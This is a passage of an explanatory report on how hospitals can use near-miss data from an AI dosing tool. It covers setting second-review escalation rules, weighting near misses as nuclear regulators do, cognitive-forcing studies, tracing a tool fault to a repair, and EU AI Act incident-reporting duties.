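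Some of these influences raise the catch rate and others lower it, and no experiment described here varied the error rate while holding everything else the same. A hospital therefore can't reliably use a catch rate from the literature to estimate how many errors it is missing. Suppose it records 300 near misses in 10,000 recommendations. If its pharmacists resemble the very experienced radiologists, who had a catch rate of 46%, the tool made about 652 errors and 352 went uncaught. If they resemble the advanced residents, who had a catch rate of 89%, it made about 337 errors and 37 went uncaught. To find out which estimate is closer, the hospital would have to audit its own work stream or seed errors into it.

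## Setting escalation rules from near-miss data

A hospital that has estimated e and c for its own work can decide where a second look is worth the time. An escalation rule sends a case to a second reviewer, a senior person or a process that doesn't use AI when the case meets stated conditions. Lee recommends responding to near misses with required second reviews and risk-based escalation rules, but doesn't say how to identify the cases that need them.

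### The escalation inequality

The hospital first splits its decisions into case classes, which are groups with similar risk, such as one drug family or one type of scan. An average over all orders could hide a class in which the tool does badly. The hospital then estimates e and c in each class from audits or seeded errors, and settles three more numbers:

- L is the average loss from an escaped error. If one escaped error in 20 does harm that the hospital values at 1,000,000, and the rest do none, L is 50,000.
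- k is the cost of one second review, which is mostly the reviewer's time.
- c₂ is the share of the errors missed by the first reviewer that the second reviewer corrects.

A recommendation is wrong with probability e, and the first reviewer fails to correct it with probability 1 − c. The second reviewer corrects a share c₂ of those errors, and each correction saves L. A second review is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds its cost:

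$$e\times(1-c)\times c_2\times L>k$$

The table applies this to three invented classes, with L = 50,000, k = 100 and c₂ = 60%.

| Class | e | c | Near-miss rate | Escaped error rate | Value of a second review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 75% | 3% | 1% | 300 | escalate |
| B | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 30 | do not escalate |
| C | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 480 | escalate first |

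A hospital that ranked these classes by near misses would put A first and B and C in a tie, but a second review is worth 16 times as much in C as in B. Class C has few near misses because its reviewers miss four errors in five, so a hospital that ranks by near misses alone can assign second reviewers to the wrong class.

A hospital can estimate the escaped error rate, e × (1 − c), directly by auditing accepted recommendations, so it could apply the inequality without counting near misses. The near-miss count is more useful for choosing a longer-term remedy. In class A, the tool is often wrong and staff usually notice, so the hospital should repair the tool. In class C, the tool is wrong half as often but staff rarely notice, so changing how they review its advice would help more.

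Some hospitals will not want to put a price on a death. They can instead set a limit on how many second reviews they would do to stop one escaped error. Stopping one takes about 167 reviews in class A, 1,667 in class B and 104 in class C. With the figures above, the limit is L divided by k, or 500. Guo and colleagues also prefer payoffs to counts, because a count gives a choice between two almost equal options the same weight as a serious blunder.

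The estimate of c₂ is the easiest to get wrong. A second reviewer who catches 60% of all errors may catch far fewer of those that the first reviewer missed. If the true figure is 10%, a second review is worth only 50 in class A and 80 in class C, which is less than it costs in either class. The hospital should measure c₂ on errors that a first reviewer has missed, such as those found in its audits.

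### Delay and the second reviewer's mistakes

A second review can also harm patients. An order may wait while somebody finds a second pharmacist, and that pharmacist may replace a right dose with a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own. If D is the average harm from delay per order, w is the share of orders on which the second reviewer spoils a right decision, and L_w is the loss each time, the inequality becomes:

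$$e\times(1-c)\times c_2\times L>k+D+w\times L_w$$

Suppose the wait does harm worth 50,000 to one patient in 1,000, so D is 50, and the second reviewer introduces errors into 0.2% of orders at a loss of 50,000 each, which adds 100. The total cost of a second review then rises from 100 to 250. Class A, at 300, barely justifies a review, while class C still does by a wide margin. In an emergency department, the wait might harm one patient in 200, which raises D to 250 and the total cost to 450, so the hospital would escalate only class C.

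The inequality also leaves out the benefit of a second reviewer undoing the first reviewer's wrong overrides. In the worked month, which had the same e and c as class A, pharmacists changed 192 right doses to wrong ones in 10,000 orders. A second reviewer who corrected 60% of those would add 576 to the value of each review, nearly twice the 300 from correcting the tool's errors.

### How nuclear regulators weight near misses

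To compare near misses of very different severity, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor Program weights an event at a power plant by the probability that it would have led to core damage (severe damage to the reactor's fuel). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a 1978 review committee, which wanted analysts to study possible warning signs as they appeared, and to the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

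Analysts start with a computer model of the plant and enter the failures that occurred. If something disrupted the reactor's operation, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If a fault left equipment unavailable without disrupting operation, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the fault lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

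In October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas 1 reactor failed to open from the control room switch. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) estimates that this raised the probability of core damage by 3 in a million. At Catawba 2 in 1996, short-circuits in a transformer during a storm cut the plant off from outside power. A breaker on an emergency generator then failed to close, and operators took almost two and a half hours to close it. NRC estimated the risk of core damage from this event at 2 in 1,000, more than 600 times the figure for the valve failure, but a simple tally would count each as one event.

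According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors that occurred from 2015 to 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of the two carried nearly 70 times the risk of one of the others.

A hospital has no comparable model of a drug order, but it can estimate the chance that a wrong recommendation would cause harm by multiplying the chances that each check would miss it and that harm would follow. Suppose pharmacists miss 2% of tenfold morphine errors, nurses miss 10% of those that get past the pharmacists, and half of the patients who receive the dose come to serious harm. A recommendation of 50 mg instead of 5 mg then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm.

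Suppose the tool recommends 8 mg. Pharmacists miss 60% of these errors, nurses miss 90% of those that get past pharmacists, and 2% of the patients who receive the dose come to serious harm. The chance of serious harm is about 1 in 93, so the 8 mg error deserves about 11 times the weight of the 50 mg error, even though it looks less alarming. If a pharmacist had accepted the 50 mg dose and a nurse had stopped it, the pharmacist's failure would already have happened, and the weight would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

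The hospital also has to weight every wrong recommendation it knows about, including escaped errors found in audits, by the chance that the first reviewer would miss it. Weighting only near misses gives class A 3% × 25% = 0.75% and class C 0.4% × 80% = 0.32%, so A still comes first. Weighting all known wrong recommendations gives 1% for A and 1.6% for C, so C comes first. NRC also doesn't rely entirely on plants' reports. One of the ten precursors from 2024 came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the plant had issued no event report.

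NRC analysts also look for faults that overlapped in time, because having two safeguards broken at once is more dangerous than having them broken at different times. A hospital could likewise check whether its dosing tool was faulty on nights when only one pharmacist was on duty.

### What triggers a second review

A rule based on case class sends every order in that class to a second reviewer, including the many that are obviously correct. Other triggers select individual orders, but each needs more data and misses some errors.

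| Trigger | What the hospital needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| case class | e and c for each class | errors in classes that don't qualify |
| the tool's stated confidence | confidence figures that fall when the tool is likely to be wrong | errors the tool makes with high confidence |
| disagreement with the initial decision | an initial decision on every order | errors the person and the tool share |
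| learned deferral | past cases in which both the person's and the tool's accuracy are known | errors unlike those in past cases |

Suppose the tool in class A reports low confidence on 1,000 of 10,000 orders and gets 200 of them wrong. Pharmacists are wary of these orders and miss only 30 of the errors. The tool also gets 200 of the other 9,000 orders wrong, and pharmacists miss 70 of those errors. Sending only the low-confidence orders to a second reviewer would cut second reviews by nine-tenths but leave out 70 of the 100 errors that pharmacists miss. A second review is worth 900 on a low-confidence order and 233 on a high-confidence one, both above the basic cost of 100. The hospital should set its confidence threshold by applying the inequality to each band of confidence, instead of assuming that only low-confidence orders are dangerous.

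Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a way to divide work by confidence. They asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false and measured how often participants were right at each probability the AI gave. They used those accuracy rates to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, then tested all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

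In one experiment, when the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were right less often than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best arrangement let the AI decide these cases and gave people the uncertain ones. This is evidence against sending confident recommendations to more reviewers, who may add more errors than they remove. But the experiment treated all errors as equally serious, and its AI was calibrated, meaning that statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true about 90% of the time. A dosing tool may be confident and wrong about a whole group of patients, and one of those errors may be fatal.

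When people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the AI's probability than without it. A signal with only three levels worked about as well, which suggests a hospital may not need finely graded confidence figures.

Lee suggests giving staff recommended thresholds. In an experiment on stroke rehabilitation, nine therapists and 20 less experienced health professionals and students assessed the quality of patients' arm movements. Instead of receiving recommended thresholds, some first tried different confidence thresholds, saw how accurate the AI had been on the cases above each one, and chose which cases to leave to it. They accepted wrong AI outputs at a rate 3.58% lower than the others did when the AI showed its confidence as a number, and 1.85% lower when it showed a picture of similar cases. These differences are small, and the movement data came from only 15 stroke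 survivors and 10 healthy people.

One rule would send an order to a second reviewer whenever the AI disagrees with the first reviewer's initial decision. In the worked month, the second reviewer would have read 820 orders, or 8% of the total, and seen 190 of the 292 wrong final decisions (65%). The rule would miss the 80 orders on which the AI and the first reviewer both started out wrong, unless their wrong doses differed. It would also require an initial decision on every order, not just on a sample.

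*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a person's answers to control what an AI does. The person lists the answers that seem possible and the AI replies with its own list, for as many rounds as the person wants. The user sets a limit on how often the AI may leave out the right answer when the person had already listed it.

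The user also chooses whether a person counts as having had the answer if it was in their latest list, in both of their last two lists, or in any list. A hospital would have to make a similar choice for its escalation rule. If a pharmacist writes 5 mg, sees the tool's 50 mg and switches, a rule that looks only at the latest answer would miss the case, because that answer agrees with the tool.

Noorani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts after each case to stay within the limit. It did so in a medical diagnosis task with people simulated by language models, and in a study where crowd workers solved picture puzzles. But it needs the right answer after every case, which is hard to provide in a hospital that waits days for an expert panel.

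In **learned deferral**, a program learns from past cases when a person is more likely than the AI to be right, and uses this to decide which of them should handle each new case. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that this works poorly when conditions change, and proposes switching between deferral strategies based on how uncertain the program is. A hospital could apply this by returning to a simple class rule when it introduces a new drug or updates the tool.

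Such a program also needs an estimate of how well the person on duty would do. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the person. Those 10 mostly used broad traits, self-reports or how far people relied on the AI. The review also reports that AI programs delegate well to people, but people delegate badly because they misjudge what they know. Pharmacists should always be able to ask for a second opinion, but the hospital can't rely on them to know when they need one.

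### Classes with too few cases

A hospital would have to audit 900 accepted orders from a class and find no errors to be 95% confident that the class's escaped error rate is below 1 in 300, the break-even point in the basic example. Even class B, with a rate of 1 in 1,000, would have only a 41% chance of passing that test. For a class with 40 orders a month, collecting 900 would take nearly two years.

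One remedy is to combine data from a small class with data from the family it belongs to. Suppose 0.5% of all opioid orders end in an escaped error, and the hospital gives this figure the same weight as 200 audited orders, one of them wrong. If an audit of 50 orders for a rarely used opioid finds two errors, the combined estimate is 3 in 250, or 1.2%, instead of 4%. If it finds none, the estimate is 1 in 250, or 0.4%. Both are above 1 in 300, so the hospital would escalate orders for the drug until it knew more. The weight of 200 reflects a judgement about how similar the drugs are, and too large a weight could hide a dangerous drug.

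Escalating a small class of orders also helps measure it, because the second reviewer reads orders that the first accepted and finds some of the errors an audit would look for.

### How a rule changes its own data

Escalation turns some errors that would have reached patients into near misses. In class C, the second reviewer stops 60% of the errors that get past the first, so the near-miss rate rises from 0.4% to 1.36%. Patients are safer as a result, but a manager who used the near-miss rate to measure danger would conclude that the danger had more than tripled.

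Recalculating the inequality from final decisions leads to a different mistake. Suppose a class has an escaped error rate of 0.6%, which makes a second review worth 180, so the hospital escalates. Second reviews reduce the rate to 0.24%. If the hospital puts that figure into the inequality, a second review seems to be worth only 72, so the hospital drops the rule, the rate returns to 0.6%, and it has to escalate again. To avoid this cycle, the hospital should calculate c from the first reviewer's decision, recorded before the second reviewer acts.

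The first reviewer may also become less careful, knowing that somebody else will check. In class A, the first reviewer catches 75% of errors alone, and the two reviewers together would catch 90%. If the first reviewer's catch rate fell to 37.5%, the two together would catch only 75%, so the hospital would pay for the second reviews without making patients any safer. The value of a second review in the inequality would rise from 300 to 750, and the hospital would conclude that it needed the rule even more. Noorani and colleagues adjust their algorithm continuously for a similar reason, since thresholds set on past cases stop being valid once the AI's responses change how people behave.

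A hospital can look for this effect by starting the rule on some wards before others and seeding the same errors in both groups. If first reviewers catch fewer of them on the wards with the rule, the second review is replacing some of their care.

### Overloaded reviewers and missing records

A second reviewer with too many orders will probably check each one less carefully. A second review is worth its cost only if c₂ is at least 20% in class A and 12.5% in class C. In class B, even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 50 per order, half the cost of the review. Adding class B to the queue could therefore make the reviews of A and C worse, with no net benefit from reviewing B.

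Waiting times grow quickly as the reviewer gets busier. Suppose a review takes six minutes on average. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, an order waits 24 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nearly two hours at 95%. D therefore depends on how many classes the hospital escalates. If there isn't enough time to review all of them, the hospital should rank classes by the benefit per minute of review. If an order in class C took twice as long to check as one in class A, A would come first.

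Staff may also avoid recording near misses if a high count brings them more work. A pharmacist who expects another form or signature could phone the doctor and have the order rewritten, so no override appears in the log. If pharmacists in class A recorded only half of their catches, the near-miss rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and a rule that applied only above 2% would no longer apply. The inequality would be less affected if an audit counted the escaped errors. The estimate of e would fall to 2.5% and the estimate of c to 60%, but the escaped error rate would still be 1%.

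Staff can also evade the escalation itself. If a rule requires a second review whenever a pharmacist's initial dose differs from the tool's, a hurried pharmacist may look at the tool's dose first and copy it. Lee proposes a measure called rule–behaviour contradiction, the share of all decisions in which a rule required escalation and nobody escalated. Dividing by all decisions can make the problem look small. If a rule covers 10% of decisions and staff ignore it half the time, the measure is 5%, even though staff skipped half of the required reviews. Neither the 5% nor the 50% includes orders that staff wrote outside the tool to avoid the rule.

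The reviewer and queue figures here are invented. None of the tests of confidence and deferral described above measured how a hospital's second reviewers cope with a growing queue or whether staff stop recording near misses. A hospital that adopts an escalation rule should therefore track waiting times and c₂ from the first week.

### Lifting an escalation

A hospital can start a rule when its best estimate of the escaped error rate is above the break-even point, but it should lift the rule only when it is confident that the rate is below that point. Requiring stronger evidence to lift the rule keeps small random changes in the estimate from repeatedly switching it on and off.

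While the rule is in force, the evidence comes from the second reviewer's findings. Because the second reviewer finds only 60% of the errors that remain, a clean record is weaker evidence than a clean audit. To be 95% confident that the escaped error rate is below 1 in 300, the hospital would need about 1,500 second reviews that found no errors, or about 3,150 that found two. It would need more reviews if c₂ is lower than 60%.

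A software update should restart the count. If the hospital escalated because of a known fault, it can lift the rule sooner by replaying past cases through the repaired tool and checking the results. It should still audit the class for a while, because staff used to a second reviewer may take time to become as careful as they were before.

### Withdrawing the AI from a class

The hospital would sometimes do better to stop showing the tool's advice. In class C, the first reviewer misses errors in 1.6% of orders, and 0.64% of orders are still wrong after the second review. At 50,000 per error, the remaining errors cost 320 per order, and the second review brings the total to 420. If pharmacists working alone would get fewer than 0.84% of these orders wrong, their errors would cost less than 420 per order, and the hospital should withdraw the tool. If they would get 3% wrong, it should keep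 both the tool and the second review. This comparison leaves out wrong overrides and the time the tool saves, but the hospital can include them.

Pharmacists' initial decisions give the best estimate of how they would do alone. Figures from before the tool arrived may be too favourable, because staff may have lost practice since then. The hospital can also compare withdrawing the tool with a third arrangement, in which two pharmacists check the order without it.

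Lee calls contexts in which people should not trust the AI's recommendations "regions-of-no-use" and suggests refining these regions in response to near misses. Such a region can be much narrower than a case class. For example, if one wrong entry makes the tool propose a tenfold dose for every patient under 40 kg, the error rate for those patients is close to 100%, even if the average for the class is good. One near miss is then enough to withdraw the tool for that group at once, provided staff can reproduce the fault.

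Somebody has to have the authority to switch the tool off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates the people who correct individual outputs from those who redesign or retrain the system and those who enforce regulations. It warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A pharmacist on a night shift should therefore be able to switch the tool off for a drug, and the people who investigate the fault can decide later whether to switch it back on.

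In the meantime, the tool can keep running with its recommendations hidden. Comparing them with the right doses would let the hospital estimate e before the tool returns. The hospital can't estimate c this way, because nobody sees the advice, so the class should come back with a second review in place.

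## Designing review so that errors are caught and learned from

A second reviewer is expensive, so a hospital can start by changing what the existing reviewer sees, and in what order, to help them catch more of the tool's errors. The best-known approach is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the reviewer has to think about the case. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples from medicine.

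### The cognitive-forcing experiment of 2021

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with AI advice. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it recommended replacing an ingredient already low in carbohydrate.

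Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, answer first and then decide whether to revise, or wait 30 seconds while they were told that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI.

| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
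| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is little reason to prefer the slowest. Participants also did better on the wrong-advice questions with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a hospital that chose a design based on staff preference might choose badly.

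Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about 20 points at picking the right ingredient.

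### When forcing blocks right advice

Forcing helped a great deal when the AI was wrong, yet accuracy across all questions barely changed. It must therefore have hurt when the AI was right. One question in four came with wrong advice, so the accuracy on the other three-quarters, x, follows from the totals:

$$0.25\times 8\%+0.75\,x=56\%\;\Rightarrow\;x=72\%\qquad 0.25\times 27\%+0.75\,x=57\%\;\Rightarrow\;x=67\%$$

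Forcing seems to have lowered performance by about five points when the advice was right. The figure is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted for differences between participants. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

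Whether forcing reduces errors overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the worked month, with 400 wrong recommendations and 9,600 right ones, a gain of 19 percentage points on the wrong ones would stop 76 more errors, but a loss of five points on the right ones would add 480. With these effects, forcing reduces total errors only if the tool is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

Pharmacists would presumably lose much less than five points, since they can usually work out a dose without the tool, whereas the online participants found the right ingredient unaided only 42% of the time. But a loss of 0.8 points when the advice is right would cancel the 76 extra catches. A hospital testing a forcing measure therefore has to count wrong overrides as well as near misses. It also makes sense to reserve forcing for classes where the tool is often wrong or a missed error could kill someone.

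### Asking for an initial decision first

A pharmacist who enters a dose before seeing the tool's recommendation can compare the two, and is unlikely to accept 50 mg after just entering 5 mg.

Forming a hypothesis before seeing advice can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026), a study of AI explanations in radiology, cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had.

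AI advice can still help after people have made their own judgment. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again, and their accuracy rose. Every student followed the same order, so it's unclear whether seeing the AI first would have helped more, or how much of the gain came from thinking about the case twice.

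Forcing measures may also have no effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing worsens automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. The 2021 result therefore does not carry over reliably to professional decisions, and a hospital should try a measure on a few wards with seeded errors before adopting it everywhere.

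### Requests, pauses and reasons

Showing advice only on request saves the pharmacist from reading unnecessary recommendations. But a pharmacist who is confidently wrong won't ask, so the tool can't correct the mistakes that people are least likely to notice themselves.

A 30-second pause on all 10,000 orders would take 83 hours, about 4% of the 2,000 hours the pharmacists spent reviewing. Limiting the pause to 1,000 opioid orders would cut that to about eight hours. People also resent pauses and learn to look away from the screen until the pause ends. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance.

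In the perspective paper *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend that people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words, but they did not test this advice. A typed reason is also useful to anyone who later investigates the case.

Asking for reasons only on overrides encourages staff to accept the tool's dose, because that becomes the quickest way to clear the queue. The hospital can avoid this by also asking for a reason on a random sample of acceptances. At 20 seconds each, reasons for the month's 502 overrides and an equal number of acceptances would take under six hours. Staff can still type "ok" as a reason, so someone has to read a few of the responses.

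### Explanations and warning signals

In the 2021 experiment, people shown an explanation with the advice had a catch rate of 8%. Explanations did better in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. A partial explanation, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, and a full explanation reduced it more.

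The difference is most likely due to the effort of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and on that view an explanation helps if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. For the dosing tool, "50 mg, because this patient regularly takes opioids" is useful because the pharmacist can check the chart in seconds and find that the claim is false. "50 mg, based on age, weight and kidney function" makes the error much harder to catch.

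The format of a language model's advice also matters. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They became more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similarly uneven effect when people saw the AI's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which is within chance, on the 76 it got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer did not show this imbalance. A dosing tool could similarly ask the pharmacist to confirm the patient's kidney function and opioid history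 before it shows a dose.

A warning on doubtful cases might avoid slowing down every decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three other language models.

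Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9) among physicians who had the warnings. The score measures the quality of reasoning, not the share of errors caught, and half of the advice was wrong, far more than in ordinary work. If all three models behind the light share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician sees a reassuring green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which may be worse than no light.

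A general warning takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that telling people that an AI can make mistakes reduced how far they adopted its bias. The effect may not last once people have read the same warning many times.

### Independent readings and limits on workload

All these designs still ask one person to judge the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that the person and the AI decide independently and that a person outside the AI's influence approve the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this arrangement did better than giving people AI advice, with or without explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. According to the paper, advice does worse because people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and follow it too seldom overall.

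A hospital could apply this by having a second pharmacist, who sees neither dose, settle the orders on which the first pharmacist and the tool disagree. The worked month had 820 such orders, and another 80 on which both started out wrong. If the second pharmacist were right on 80% of the 820, 164 errors would remain among them. Adding the other 80 gives 244 errors for the month, against 292 under ordinary review. To improve on ordinary review, the second pharmacist would have to be right on more than 74% of the disputed orders, which are the harder ones.

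Limits on workload have the weakest evidence, because none of these experiments set a limit and measured the catch rate. The argument for them is that every other measure takes time. In the worked month, pharmacists have 12 minutes per order. If the hospital halved its staff, they would have six, and a forced pause or a typed reason would use part of that. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that human review can exist on paper while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. Under a limit of five orders an hour, a day with 20% more orders needs 20% more pharmacist hours, or some patients wait. The hospital can find out whether the extra hours are worth paying for by seeding errors on busy and quiet shifts and comparing the catch rates.

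### Following one near miss to a repair

After staff catch an error, the hospital needs to find out why the tool was wrong so that it can protect later patients too. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* (Magouliotis, Androutsopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which staff recognise an event, analyse it and change the system. The review covers chest surgery and doesn't estimate how much the loop reduces harm, but the steps also apply to the dosing tool.

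When the pharmacist in the earlier example corrects the order for 50 mg of morphine to 5 mg, the software logs the correction and the facts the tool used, then prompts for a reason. The pharmacist types "never had opioids", which takes ten seconds and doesn't require a form.

A blinded panel then agrees that any dose from 2.5 to 7.5 mg would have been acceptable, which confirms a near miss. A safety officer grades the worst plausible outcome as catastrophic and records that the pharmacist caught the error when first reading the advice, through a routine check of the chart.

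To find the cause, staff rerun the order, changing one fact at a time. They find that when the field for regular opioid use is blank, the tool treats the patient as taking opioids. That afternoon, they switch off its opioid recommendations for patients whose field is blank.

Next, the reviewers search for similar orders, including the ones pharmacists accepted. Over six months, 240 opioid orders had a blank field. In 204 of them, the tool guessed correctly that the patient took opioids regularly. In the other 36, the dose was too high. Pharmacists corrected 31 of these and accepted five, in which the tool had proposed 10 or 15 mg, which look much less alarming than 50 mg. Nurses stopped two of the five, and three patients received the wrong dose. The hospital contacts those patients to check whether they were harmed.

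Nobody would have found the three patients by studying the original near miss alone. The search also helps the hospital choose a repair. Having the tool give no dose until somebody fills in the field is better than having it treat a blank as "never takes opioids", which would have given too little pain relief to the 204 patients who did take them. The hospital can also show the patient's opioid history next to the dose on the screen, so that a pharmacist can spot a false entry.

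To check the repair, staff run the 240 old orders through the new version, along with a sample of other orders in case the update broke something else. These tests can't show how people will respond to the new rule. A hurried doctor may tick "yes" just to get a dose, and so bring back the same error. So over the next three months a pharmacist compares 120 entries with the patients' medication histories. Even if all 120 are right, up to 2.5% of entries could still be wrong, based on the rule of three's 95% confidence limit. The hospital repeats the check after each software update and at six months, when the actions still in place are counted for As'ad's learning yield.

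Somebody should also tell the pharmacist who caught the error what came of it. Magouliotis and colleagues list poor feedback among the reasons staff don't report near misses, along with hierarchy and fear for their reputations.

### Why near misses make bad personal targets

Rewarding the pharmacists who catch the most errors would change how they work, and chance dominates individual figures anyway. A pharmacist with a target of ten near misses a month can reach it by overriding every doubtful dose. An expert panel would exclude the needless overrides from the count, but patients would still have received the changed doses. If near misses instead count against a pharmacist or a ward, because they suggest that something nearly went wrong, the easy response is to correct the order by phone and leave no record.

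*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which online workers could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who knew that a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI followed it less and were less accurate. Pharmacists who believe that their managers value independence may likewise reject good dose recommendations from an AI to look careful.

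Targets for a low override rate are no better, because the override rate is as ambiguous as the near-miss rate. It can be low because the tool is rarely wrong or because the pharmacist hardly checks. A manager who pressed for a lower rate would be pushing careful pharmacists to let more errors through and praising careless ones.

A hospital can set goals that individuals can't easily game, such as the time between a confirmed near miss and a repair, or the share of seeded errors that a whole team catches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but a count of overrides doesn't measure either.

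### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 12 requires the systems to keep records, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains, and those records could supply much of a near-miss log. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could provide an override button and annual training on automation bias while its pharmacists still miss most of the tool's errors.

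Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm that results. The definition in Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

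A morphine dose that a pharmacist corrects leads to none of these, so a near miss falls outside the duty as worded. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. To meet the definition, the malfunction must still lead to the harm. If one of the three patients who received a wrong dose had been seriously injured, the case would qualify.

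Other EU rules go somewhat further. The Medical Device Regulation, which covers much clinical software, counts an incident as serious if it "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health, so an overdose recommended by a dosing tool could be reportable even if it was caught. For general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the most capable ones), act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists near-miss data among the contents of a serious-incident report. Providers include this data when it is part of a pattern connected to the incident, so near misses without a serious incident don't trigger a report.

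The Commission's and Hunton's pages give August 2026 as the start of the Article 73 reporting duty, but they predate the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and emergency triage. The later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include a dosing tool classed as a medical device. Since the reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, it will presumably take practical effect on the same dates.

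The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to 31 August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses in only six. The indicator combines the two, so a country might qualify mainly by reporting actual harm, and fewer than six may have an established scheme that accepts near misses. Hospitals don't have to wait for a national scheme, because existing patient safety systems already take near-miss reports. A pharmacist can report a wrong dose from an AI tool in the same way as one from a colleague.
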